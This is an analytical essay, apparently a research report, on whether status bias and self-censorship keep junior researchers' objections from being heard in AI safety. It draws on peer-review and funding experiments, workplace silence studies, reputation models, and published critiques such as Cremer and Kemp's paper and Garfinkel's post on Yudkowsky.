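An author's reputation can affect whether people choose to review a paper at all. In Huber's experiment, 38.5 per cent of those who answered an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7 per cent when the invitation named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be chance. At the web search conference, where reviewers could request papers, those who saw names requested 22 per cent fewer and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

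A stronger test of attention comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers and computer scientists write the internet's technical standards. In the early 2000s it received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each. It announced new proposals by email, and between 2000 and 2003 its overloaded staff often replaced the authors' names in these announcements with "et al.". This created an accidental experiment, because the decision depended on how busy the staff were and not on who the authors were.

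In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) compared their study to a story in which a committee rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. In their study of internet proposals, they counted authors as high-status if they had chaired a working group, a job much like editing a journal. They measured how much the chance of publication fell when "et al." hid a chair's name, compared with when it hid an ordinary author's. In the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), names account for up to three quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors.

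When a chair's name was visible in the announcement, the proposal drew more discussion on the mailing lists and went through more rounds of revision. The effect is surprisingly large, given that anyone could open the proposal and find the names on its front page. Many people probably never opened it. Hiding the name made no difference to proposals that a working group had in effect commissioned, which received more attention anyway.

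Attention can improve a proposal as well as advertise it, and the same could be true of objections. If a well-known critic posts a half-right objection, dozens of people may help to fix it, while the same objection from a stranger goes uncorrected.

Simcoe and Waguespack also found some evidence for the filter view. The chairs' published proposals did not turn out worse than other people's, as would be expected if the engineers had simply been lenient towards chairs. Other members of the task force cited the chairs' proposals more often, and patents and academic articles cited them about as often as other people's. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that a name was a useful guide to quality. Outside citations are better evidence, since insiders may cite chairs because they are chairs, and outside citations showed the chairs' work to be no better than anybody else's.

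### Whether recognition feeds on itself

A scientist's reputation could also bring opportunities that make later work better or more visible. To separate reputation from the quality of the work, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, counted citations only to papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, a coveted honour in biomedical research. The honour and its money could not have improved these earlier papers. The researchers paired each paper with a closely similar one by a strong contender who had not won.

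The winners' old papers had a small, brief gain in citations after the prize. The effect looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientist and not for that of each paper, which is a reason to distrust simple comparisons between famous and obscure people. The small gain also suggests that scientists in an established field do not change their minds much about existing work when its author wins a prize.

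Money appears to have a more lasting effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch programme that gave €250,000 grants to people who had recently finished their doctorates. The funder ranked applicants by score and paid everyone above a cut-off, so those just above and just below it were very similar. Yet over the next eight years the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years on (28 per cent compared with 19 per cent).

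Narrow winners did not later publish more or attract more citations than narrow losers, so their later grants do not seem to have rewarded better results. The first grant may, however, have given them time to write better applications. Part of the gap in later grants arose because only 40 per cent of losers applied for the next grant up, compared with 59 per cent of winners. Ten per cent of all losers won one, compared with 26 per cent of all winners. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent would have won. On that rough calculation, lower application rates explain a little under a third of the gap. The true share could be smaller, because the losers who did not apply may have had the weakest chances.

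The Dutch programme is the main source of money for young scientists in the country, so missing out may do more harm there than elsewhere. But a study of British medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that an early grant led to more research income later and, across the whole sample, to no other difference in academic output. If AI safety works the same way, some of the gap between its established and unknown researchers is due to luck several years ago. People deciding whose objection to take seriously would then be relying partly on that luck.

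### Where quality is hard to judge

Even a fair-minded reader may rate the same text higher under a better name. Suppose the reader starts with an expectation based on the author's record, then reads the work and forms an opinion that is right on average but often somewhat off. The standard way to combine the two is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (opinion from reading) + (1 − w) × (expectation from the name), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

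Here s is how much quality varies among works by authors with that record, and e is the typical size of the reader's error. If s is 1 and e is 0.5, as in a field where work is easy to judge, then w is 0.8 and the name gets a weight of 0.2. If s is still 1 but e is 2, as in a field where work is hard to judge, then w is 0.2 and the name gets a weight of 0.8. A reader who expects a famous author's work to be one point better will rate the same text 0.2 points higher in the easy field and 0.8 points higher in the hard one.

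Defenders of the filter view can therefore justify letting an author's name influence the verdict somewhat, even after reading the argument. The case is weaker when readers have time to study the argument, because careful study reduces the error in their own judgment. It also depends on the author's track record being a good guide, which it won't be if most famous researchers succeeded by luck. And what is sensible for one reader can be bad for a community, because the mistakes of people who all rely on the same name don't cancel out.

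The evidence mostly fits this account. Azoulay and colleagues found that the honour increased citations more for papers that were in less prominent journals, were in new areas of science or combined several fields, and for winners who had been less well established. In all these cases readers had less information to judge by. The commissioned internet standards fit too, since a working group had already vouched for them. Huber's finding that the most-cited reviewers were no less swayed by the name fits less well, because one would expect them to be better judges.

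AI safety research looks hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions, and four people scored each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, others preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

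The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig's team compared the new scores with those of people who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement was 49 per cent over all 353 comparisons, so discussion did not help in general. It was 68 per cent in the 65 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence. To build a test for AI models, the team deliberately kept only the clearest cases, 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated agreement on those pairs at 77 per cent, or 83 per cent by a stricter method that covered only 50 of them.

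The numbers may make the field look more divided than it is. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first reading, and transcripts of their discussions show that some disagreements came from misreading. Proposals from a single model may also be more alike in quality than proposals from different people. But many disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and more time might not settle those. Busy researchers may also spend less than six minutes on a forum post by someone they don't know.

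The claim that most beginners' ideas are bad assumes that experts can recognize a bad idea. Perhaps they can, since spotting a hopeless idea is easier than ranking two passable ones. But the scores that Baig and colleagues collected suggest that in less clear-cut cases, one expert's dismissal is weak evidence of what another would say.

### From papers to objections

Unlike a paper, an objection has a target, whose reputation also affects how it is judged. Someone reading a newcomer's criticism of Yudkowsky expects little of the critic and a lot of Yudkowsky. None of the experiments varied the name of the person criticised, so they may understate the difficulty newcomers face. They could also overstate it. AI safety researchers see themselves as people who enjoy correcting the famous, and they might be less easily impressed than reviewers for a finance journal, though these studies can't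 settle whether they are.

How much an author's fame matters depends largely on the kind of objection. If a critic points to a bug in code or a mistake in a proof, readers can check it, and the critic's name should matter little once anyone competent has looked. Grete Hermann found such a mistake in von Neumann's proof, but had trouble getting people to look. An objection that a whole research agenda rests on a false assumption, or will fail with much more capable systems, is closer to the proposals that experts could not agree on. Most of the "deep" critiques that ConcernedEAs say the community resists are of this kind, so status bias should hurt them most, even if nobody is trying to resist them.

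Unlike journal reviewers, who have agreed to read the whole paper, forum readers can stop at the title. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are therefore more like the internet engineers' mailing lists than a journal, and the engineers' experience suggests that a critic's name has much of its effect before anyone considers the argument. Early karma votes could add to that effect. But a forum also has many readers, and a stranger's point can get a hearing if just one of them takes it up and explains it well.

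An experiment on the forums themselves would be better than any of these analogies. It could present the same objection under a well-known name, an unknown name and no name, with a deliberate mistake in some versions. If readers missed the mistake more often under the well-known name, status would be getting in the way of correction. Tomkins and colleagues refused on principle to lie to participants, and Huber and colleagues avoided inventing authors by using a paper that Smith and Inoua had really written together. A famous and a junior alignment researcher could likewise write an objection together. The difficult part would be keeping participants from comparing versions. Huber's team gave everyone at the same institution the same version, but AI safety researchers who compare notes often live together while working for different organisations.

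## Whether junior researchers keep objections to themselves

Most of the evidence on unspoken objections in AI safety comes from people who later admitted they had kept quiet. Research on silence in other settings is more systematic, but most of it concerns offices and the stock market.

### What alignment researchers report

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, finished a doctorate on AI alignment in 2022 and published a list of mistakes he had made during it. One was that he "filtered the world through a status lens". When a high-status person's comment confused him, he passed over the confusing part because he assumed he had misread it. He agreed in principle that such modesty was unproductive, but it never occurred to him that the claim "seems obviously dumb and wrong".

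Turner had also worried about upvotes and about somebody tearing one of his posts apart. He noticed how much this had shaped his work when a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, brought him a new theory of alignment. Turner thought there was about a 5 per cent chance that it marked a fairly short path to solving the whole problem. He decided to publicise it anyway, expecting to look a little silly. Earlier in his doctorate he would have waited until he understood every part. He now called that attitude "Cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism".

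Quintin Pope replied that long-standing alignment researchers have status in the community, which pushes others to imitate and impress them. He described two ways in which people avoid saying that a higher-status person has made a simple mistake. Some assume that the person must be right, which keeps them from losing status or making an enemy. Others treat the mistake as more complicated than it is, so that pointing it out will not sound like an insult. Their objections do get posted, but in a form that is harder to follow and easier to dismiss.

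Pope thought the pressure affected what people privately thought as well as what they said. In his early years, Turner often had no objection to hold back, so he was deferring rather than censoring himself.

One reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself. A new doctoral student who finds an expert's paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, and this becomes less likely with experience. The reader also thought it sensible to build credibility first and use it on a long shot later. This is the filter view applied to one's own doubts, and it is often right. But some doubts are quick to check. Turner doubted a claim he had read that dogs salivate at the sight of food without learning to, and within about eight minutes he found Pavlov's original lectures. They described puppies raised only on milk, which did not salivate when shown bread or meat.

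*The Seeker's Game* collects similar stories from Berkeley, where its author formally interviewed fewer than ten people in February 2023 and spoke more casually with about 30. Most worked on AI alignment to some extent. It presents the experiences of about ten of them in short sketches under pseudonyms. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoids asking stupid questions because people who thought him dumb would not want to mentor him. "Taurus" has doubts about Anthropic's deal with Google but does not raise them with friends who work at Anthropic, partly because he may apply for a job there.

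Others in the sketches keep their objections to themselves for reasons that have little to do with powerful people. "Seyton" does not criticise others' alignment research because he expects long, defensive arguments that resolve nothing. He has considered using a pseudonym but doubts that anyone would read what he wrote. "Othello" suspects that a friend's work at an AI company could end in disaster, but finds it too awkward to say so.

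The author picked some of the sketches because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common such silence is. The author also asked the interviewees months later whether they still endorsed what they had said. Of the six who had described censoring themselves at work, two no longer endorsed their statements, three endorsed them less strongly and one had not changed. The five who changed may have grown more secure, or they may have exaggerated in the first place.

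After moving to Berkeley, a member of the LessWrong team kept hearing that many people were afraid of annoying an important funder, and wrote *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* in response. The writer thought they overestimated both the risk and the size of the penalty, and that they should speak even if they were penalised. But the writer's own worst case was going back to software engineering, and the writer acknowledged that others have less to fall back on. A commenter had also considered these fears irrational, until a longtermist organisation rejected the commenter's application for not being convinced by longtermism. An organisation may reasonably want staff who share its aims, but somebody wondering whether to criticise longtermism in public would still notice the risk.

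### When speaking up pays

One can think of voicing an objection as a bet. Suppose a critic gains G if the objection is right and loses L if it is wrong, and believes with probability p that it is right. Speaking then has an expected value of

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (G + L). If G is 1 and L is 3, the critic needs to be more than 75 per cent confident. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured what a mistaken objection costs a junior alignment researcher. An established researcher who would lose only 0.5 could speak at anything above 33 per cent. A good job offer from outside the field lowers L in the same way, which may be why the LessWrong employee found other people's silence so puzzling.

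The field as a whole should want a much lower threshold. If it gains 10 from a correct objection and loses 1 in wasted reading time from a mistaken one, it benefits from hearing anyone who is more than 9 per cent confident. In this example, objections held with between 9 and 75 per cent confidence are worth voicing for the field's sake but not for the critic's. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, describes the same imbalance in public debate, where the benefit of speaking is often spread across many people, mostly others, while the damage to a reputation is personal and lasting. Turner's bet on Pope's theory shows how much depends on whose gains a person counts. At 5 per cent confidence, speaking is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss, which is plausible if the gain is a solution to alignment and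 the loss is some embarrassment.

A critic needs to be more confident before speaking up if readers may fail to recognise a correct objection. Let r be the chance that they do recognise it, and suppose that failing to convince anyone is as bad for the critic as being wrong. The threshold in the first example then rises from 0.75 to 0.75 / r. If r is 0.9, the critic needs to be 83 per cent confident. If r is below 0.75, even a critic who is certain does better to keep quiet. The safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited could barely agree on which of two proposals was better, so a newcomer might reasonably keep quiet about anything that readers cannot easily check. Status bias in judging objections would therefore also reduce the number that people voice.

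### When being right still costs something

The bet assumes that a critic who turns out to be right benefits. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a case where this is false. A social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Because racists also oppose affirmative action, stating her conclusion will make listeners a little more likely to think she is racist, and they may then discount everything else she tells them.

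In Morris's model, an adviser has imperfect evidence about which of two things is true and sends a message to a decision maker. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased adviser always wants to push the decision in one direction. The decision maker then learns the truth and revises their opinion of the adviser, and the two repeat the process with a new question.

Some numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the decision maker starts out 90 per cent sure that the adviser is good, and the adviser's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. A biased adviser always sends the suspect message, and a good one reports honestly. If the adviser sends the suspect message and it proves true, the decision maker's confidence that the adviser is good becomes

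(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88.

The adviser's reputation fell even though she was right. It would have fallen to about 0.64 if she had been wrong, and risen to 1 if she had sent the safe message, which only good advisers send here. Reputation matters to her because it determines how much influence she will have next time. If a decision maker with no other information thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely, a warning from an adviser with a reputation of 0.9 raises that estimate to about 75 per cent, while a warning from an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 raises it only to 60 per cent.

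Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about the future, she stops reporting honestly and the decision maker learns nothing from her. This can happen even if she cares only about getting good decisions made. But the same concern about the future also restrains biased advisers and can help the decision maker find out who is biased, so the overall effect can be good or bad.

Nobody appears to have tested the model on AI safety researchers, but it matches what ConcernedEAs wrote about the phrase "value-aligned": someone who argues that the field exaggerates a risk may be correct and still sound as if they don't share its aims. Turner and Pope worried instead about looking stupid. Morris points to earlier work by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers who want to seem clever say what everyone expects. A critic who fears looking stupid can at least hope that being proved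 right will help.

People may keep objections to themselves even when they have hard evidence. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) changes the model so that the adviser can hide facts but cannot invent them. Good advisers still withhold a fact if they care enough about their reputations and biased advisers are more likely to share it, because sharing it could make listeners suspect them of bias. Surveys that Orzach cites suggest that senior researchers censor themselves too. In one, 91 per cent of psychology professors said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in their publications.

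In Orzach's model, advisers who care enough about their reputations can avoid this problem by committing to a disclosure policy before they see the data. A junior researcher who wants to check a famous alignment result could preregister the replication and promise to publish the result whatever it is. Orzach notes that researchers can rarely make such a commitment binding on their own, so a journal or funder would have to hold them to it.

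### How common silence is at work

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) report the best-known figure on silence in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of the 40 full-time employees they interviewed, 34 (85 per cent) said that "on at least one occasion, they had felt unable to raise an issue" with a boss despite thinking it important. All 40 were part-time MBA students at a large city university. They worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average.

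Most people who have worked for a few years could probably meet this low standard. When the interviewers asked how people felt in general, about half said they were comfortable raising problems with those above them. Another 27 per cent were comfortable only with certain people or subjects, and 23 per cent clearly said they were not comfortable. The 85 per cent figure comes from 40 people, so its margin of error runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. Even that range assumes a random sample, but the participants were volunteers who were entered in a raffle for a restaurant voucher.

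The reasons that people gave are more useful than the headline figure. Most gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A feeling that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
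| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter mentioned retaliation, while more worried about being labelled. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once people hear that a coworker is a troublemaker, they start to read that person's questions as attempts to cause trouble. They leave the person out of discussions and help less, and the person's work then suffers. In a field where researchers rely on one another for references, introductions and comments on drafts, a reputation for "poor epistemics" could do the same harm, even if no funder or employer decides to punish anyone.

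Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 indicated that colleagues also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be cautious by watching what happened to other people. Fear may also have led them to exaggerate the danger of speaking up, because frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear.

Milliken and colleagues did not compare junior with senior staff, so their interviews cannot show how much rank contributes to silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* summarises later research on power by one of them, Elizabeth Morrison, with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. In a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, feeling powerless was a key factor in people's silence. It mattered less when supervisors were open to hearing from their staff. This is encouraging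 for AI safety, since a mentor can become more approachable without giving up status.

### Whether boldness costs young people more

Finance offers evidence on actual penalties. Security analysts publicly forecast companies' earnings, so each forecast can be compared with the consensus and, later, with the actual earnings. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew about the penalty.

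This caution may keep useful information from investors. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that boldness increases with experience, and that bold forecasts are more accurate than those that follow the herd. But timid analysts would not necessarily do better by being bolder, because analysts probably depart from the consensus when they know something, and those who know nothing special are right to stay near it.

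An earnings forecast can be checked within months, but an objection to an alignment agenda may concern systems that do not exist yet. Until they do, nobody can prove the objection right or wrong. This could protect junior critics from being shown to be mistaken, but it also means that colleagues may judge them for years by whatever impression the objection made. The evidence on whether critics in AI safety have lost jobs or funding consists of individual cases.

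### Whether outsiders have less to fear

Sociologists have long suspected that people at the bottom of a hierarchy feel freer to break with convention than those in the middle. *Middle-Status Conformity* (Phillips and Zuckerman, 2001) restates this idea, arguing that people at the top are secure enough to deviate and people at the bottom have nothing to gain by conforming, while those in the middle are careful because they can still rise or fall.

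Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) described the two tests. In the first, the highest- and lowest-ranked stock analysts were the most likely to advise investors to sell a stock. Such advice can anger the company's management and cut off the analyst's sources, and it made up fewer than 5 per cent of analysts' recommendations in 1996. The second test followed 516 Silicon Valley law firms over 50 years. Again, mostly firms at the top and bottom took up family law, a less prestigious specialty than corporate law.

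This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who also studied analysts. But the theory expects boldness from low-ranked people who have realised that they will not rise, and beginners still hope to. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang found something similar in data from 1991 to 2007. Analysts who were behind partway through a contest for status or pay were more likely than those ahead to make their forecasts bolder, especially if they were inexperienced.

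The theory also applies only under narrow conditions. The hierarchy has to be fairly stable, and people at the bottom need another audience to turn to. Without one, Phillips and Zuckerman expected outsiders to conform even more to show that they belong. Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) say in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited* that later researchers have mostly ignored these conditions.

Prato and colleagues then studied conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969. Among German and Austrian conductors, whose origins carried prestige in classical music, those with middling careers were the most conventional. Among all other conductors, those with middling careers were the least conventional. People whom others do not expect to succeed may conform when their standing is low, to prove themselves, and when it is high, to protect it.

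A machine-learning professor who thinks alignment research is misguided has another audience, with its own conferences and jobs, but applicants to MATS usually want to impress the people whose work they might criticize. Transformer describes a community in which young researchers can "get trained, find funding, and self-publish" without ever leaving it. Many of them could get well-paid work elsewhere in technology, which limits how much they can lose, but most would have to give up the work they came to do. If the theory holds in AI safety, the quietest people should be those trying to get in or hoping for a permanent post, like Taurus with his possible job at Anthropic, while outsiders who no longer hope to join the field should speak freely.

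### Measuring silence in AI safety teams

In *“Prestige Tax”*, James-Hartree (April 2026) asked people with less than five years' experience at AI safety organisations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood to fill in an anonymous four-minute survey. The questions covered what they withheld, why, and how much it mattered. James-Hartree promised to share the combined results on the EA Forum but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The request drew little attention. A copy of the thread shows a score of 5 and one comment, in which James-Hartree asked readers to pass the survey on.

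The request also misreports its main evidence. It cites Milliken and colleagues for the claim that 85 per cent of employees "withheld important information from supervisors due to fear of social consequences". The figure represents 34 people who remembered staying silent at least once, for a mixture of reasons, so it doesn't describe employees in general or show that fear was the only motive. Telling respondents beforehand that silence is a "systemic failure mode" could also influence their answers. The organisation behind the survey, the Institute for Classical Dialogue, explores ways to improve how research teams communicate, so it has some interest in finding a problem.

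A better survey would start with a list of everyone it is meant to cover. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* is a partial model. Its author wrote directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached five other groups through a representative at each. In a survey about withheld objections, though, an invitation from management might scare off the people who are withholding them, so an outside researcher should send it.

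A low response rate would be a particular problem. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell ignored an invitation to a different survey of AI researchers, and told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that such surveys probably attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". People who are keen to be heard may be the least likely to stay silent at work, or may have a grievance. Whoever runs the survey would need to know how many people ignored the invitation, and ideally follow up with some of them.

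A survey should ask about recent events, because asking whether someone has ever held back an objection will produce a large number that means little. It should ask how many objections a person had to colleagues' work in the past month and how many they raised. It should then ask about the latest one they kept to themselves, including how confident they were, whose work it concerned and why they said nothing. The reasons would help separate deference from self-censorship. Senior researchers should answer the same questions, because they keep quiet too. If half of junior researchers and 30 per cent of senior ones had withheld an objection, the survey would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

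Anonymity is hard to promise in teams of ten, where a job title and a start date may identify someone. One remedy is to have each respondent toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" was prompted by the coin. If 70 per cent say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 40 per cent. In this example, the method needs about three and a half times as many respondents to get an equally precise estimate, and AI safety may be too small a field to provide them.

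Researchers would have to observe behaviour to detect the objections that Turner never let himself form, because a questionnaire could not count them. For instance, they could check whether people spot a planted mistake less often when the work carries a famous name. In 2022 the organisers of UAI, an AI conference, took a step towards observing behaviour by comparing discussions in which reviewers could see one another's names with discussions in which they could not.

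## What happened to researchers who published objections

A researcher who withholds an objection is partly guessing how people would react to it. Three cases of published objections are documented well enough to compare such guesses with what happened. Two of these critiques were about AI safety. The earliest was about existential risk studies, a wider field that also covers nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes, but shares some major funders with AI safety.

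### A paper that senior scholars tried to stop

At the end of 2021, two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, released a paper arguing that their field lacked a rigorous and safe method. They focused on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism (the hope of transforming humanity through technology). They considered it the field's original and most influential approach, and said it built moral values into what looked like a neutral analysis of risk. They also asked why differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, was more feasible than banning the dangerous ones.

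Cremer wrote in a forum post announcing *Democratising Risk* that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had assured the pair that the community welcomed criticism, and had then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending major funders. These reviewers warned in private that people who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

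Many reviewers engaged carefully and improved the arguments, but some accused Cremer and her co-author of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, though she was judging her own critics and gave no figures. Several people told the authors privately that they agreed but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

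The funders who replied under the post all supported the authors' right to publish. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and invited anyone who wanted money for in-depth critical work to email him. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. A representative of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the organisation, and the head of EA Funds offered to consider paying for critiques.

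The paper's arguments were received less warmly. One commenter thought it attempted too much at once and often backed its claims with a citation or two instead of an argument. The same commenter was surprised that none of the reviewers had raised the obvious defence of differential development. A defender replied that the authors were only trying to show how values shape the analysis and why a lack of diversity does harm, not to refute the techno-utopian approach.

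The first commenter also took the merit view that funders can reasonably withdraw support from people who consistently argue badly. But the commenter saw a problem with this view, because the people who decide whether a criticism is bad usually work within the approach being criticized.

Aaron Gertler, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and disclosed that he was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest answer on funding. He thought that if senior scholars had expressed these fears, the fears were unwarranted. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that one paper would end that funding. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy grants to lose. Gertler had seen important people give weak answers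 to good criticism, but he had spent a lot of time looking for a proven case of retaliation and had found only vague accusations, even from people who had left the community.

Cremer agreed with much of this. She had also seen no good evidence for the scholars' fears, and her own experience with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She worried more about people lower in the funding hierarchy, who influenced junior researchers' funding and jobs and acted on the fear whether or not it was true. A funder's promise does little for a student whose supervisor does not believe it. Gertler's evidence was mostly about institutions, and a grants database would not show lost references or contracts.

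One forum user suggested a different explanation through a story about an imaginary researcher at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The researcher's first paper attacks GiveWell's whole approach. The director privately thinks the work is unoriginal but doesn't want to make an enemy, so the director says that publishing it would endanger the funding. Something like this could have happened to Cremer and Kemp, since blaming a funder is easier than telling colleagues that their paper is weak. The user offered no evidence, and an anonymous commenter called the story a "thinly-veiled attempt at character assassination". Critics who publish under their own names have to expect this sort of public guessing about their motives and ability.

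Cremer reported losing mainly personal and professional relationships, a great deal of time, and sleep. She did not report losing a grant. The funders' promises were now public, and a contest with prizes for criticism followed in 2022. But Cremer had wanted more, including breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and making funding decisions transparent. By Manifund's figures for 2026, Coefficient alone still provides about half of AI safety funding.

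### Questioning Yudkowsky's track record

Ben Garfinkel had more standing than Cremer and Kemp when he criticised Yudkowsky, the best-known figure in the field. He was an established researcher on AI governance and had already pointed out gaps in the usual arguments for AI risk, both in slides and on a podcast. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, known as "Death with Dignity", that treated extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He worried that people, especially newcomers, were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate because it came from him.

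Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more deference than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel cited a series of Yudkowsky's old predictions as evidence. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

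In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would improve itself and quickly transform the world. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had been far too confident in the early 2010s, when he put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent based on arguments with important gaps.

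Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and gave himself roughly even odds of having to correct something. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, still downvoted the post and called its central claim transparently false. Ngo considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get some things badly wrong, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He also thought that arguments about deference easily become arguments about status, and that Garfinkel had not been careful enough to avoid simply lowering Yudkowsky's status.

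Garfinkel replied that being original and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a fatal pandemic can save humanity in only 0.01 per cent of cases. If the chance is 50 per cent, preventing the pandemic can save humanity in half of cases, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable.

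Ngo answered that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still give his worldview a lot of weight. Suppose the value of some project depends on claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90 per cent likely and everyone else in the field thinks 10 per cent likely. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives him 30 per cent of the weight gets

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21.

This is only about twice the 10 per cent the rest of the field would give, so Ngo thought the choice mattered much less than Shah thought. But the 30 per cent is an assumption, and Garfinkel's dispute was about how much weight Yudkowsky should get.

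Garfinkel later wrote a long list of what he would change. He accepted that the post had not properly supported its main claim, because it never weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his long experience and early insights. He also said he should have explained where the examples came from. He had first meant to say that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he could not show that the examples were representative. After comments from Shah and another reader, he thought he might drop the example of Yudkowsky using theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave.

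He stood by his main criticism, that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and still thought the records of influential thinkers should be open to public discussion. He pointed out that "Death with Dignity" had caused a big reaction without making any substantial new argument, and doubted that the same essay by someone else would have had nearly as much impact. This is fair evidence of deference in AI safety, though readers may also have reacted to the news that the field's founder had given up hope.

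Nothing in the exchange suggests that the post damaged Garfinkel's career, and the objections to it were mostly reasoned. Other critics of Yudkowsky have had mixed receptions. Among later posts that link to Garfinkel's, "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" had 110 points on LessWrong, while "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" had −32. The second essay was posted on the EA Forum within a minute of its appearance on LessWrong, and had 47 points there. A critic's reception depends partly on where the criticism appears, perhaps because LessWrong's readers are more loyal to Yudkowsky or better at spotting mistakes about him.

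### A physicist checks the AI 2027 model

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes much better than the best humans at every mental task by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. One of the scenario's several research supplements contained a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

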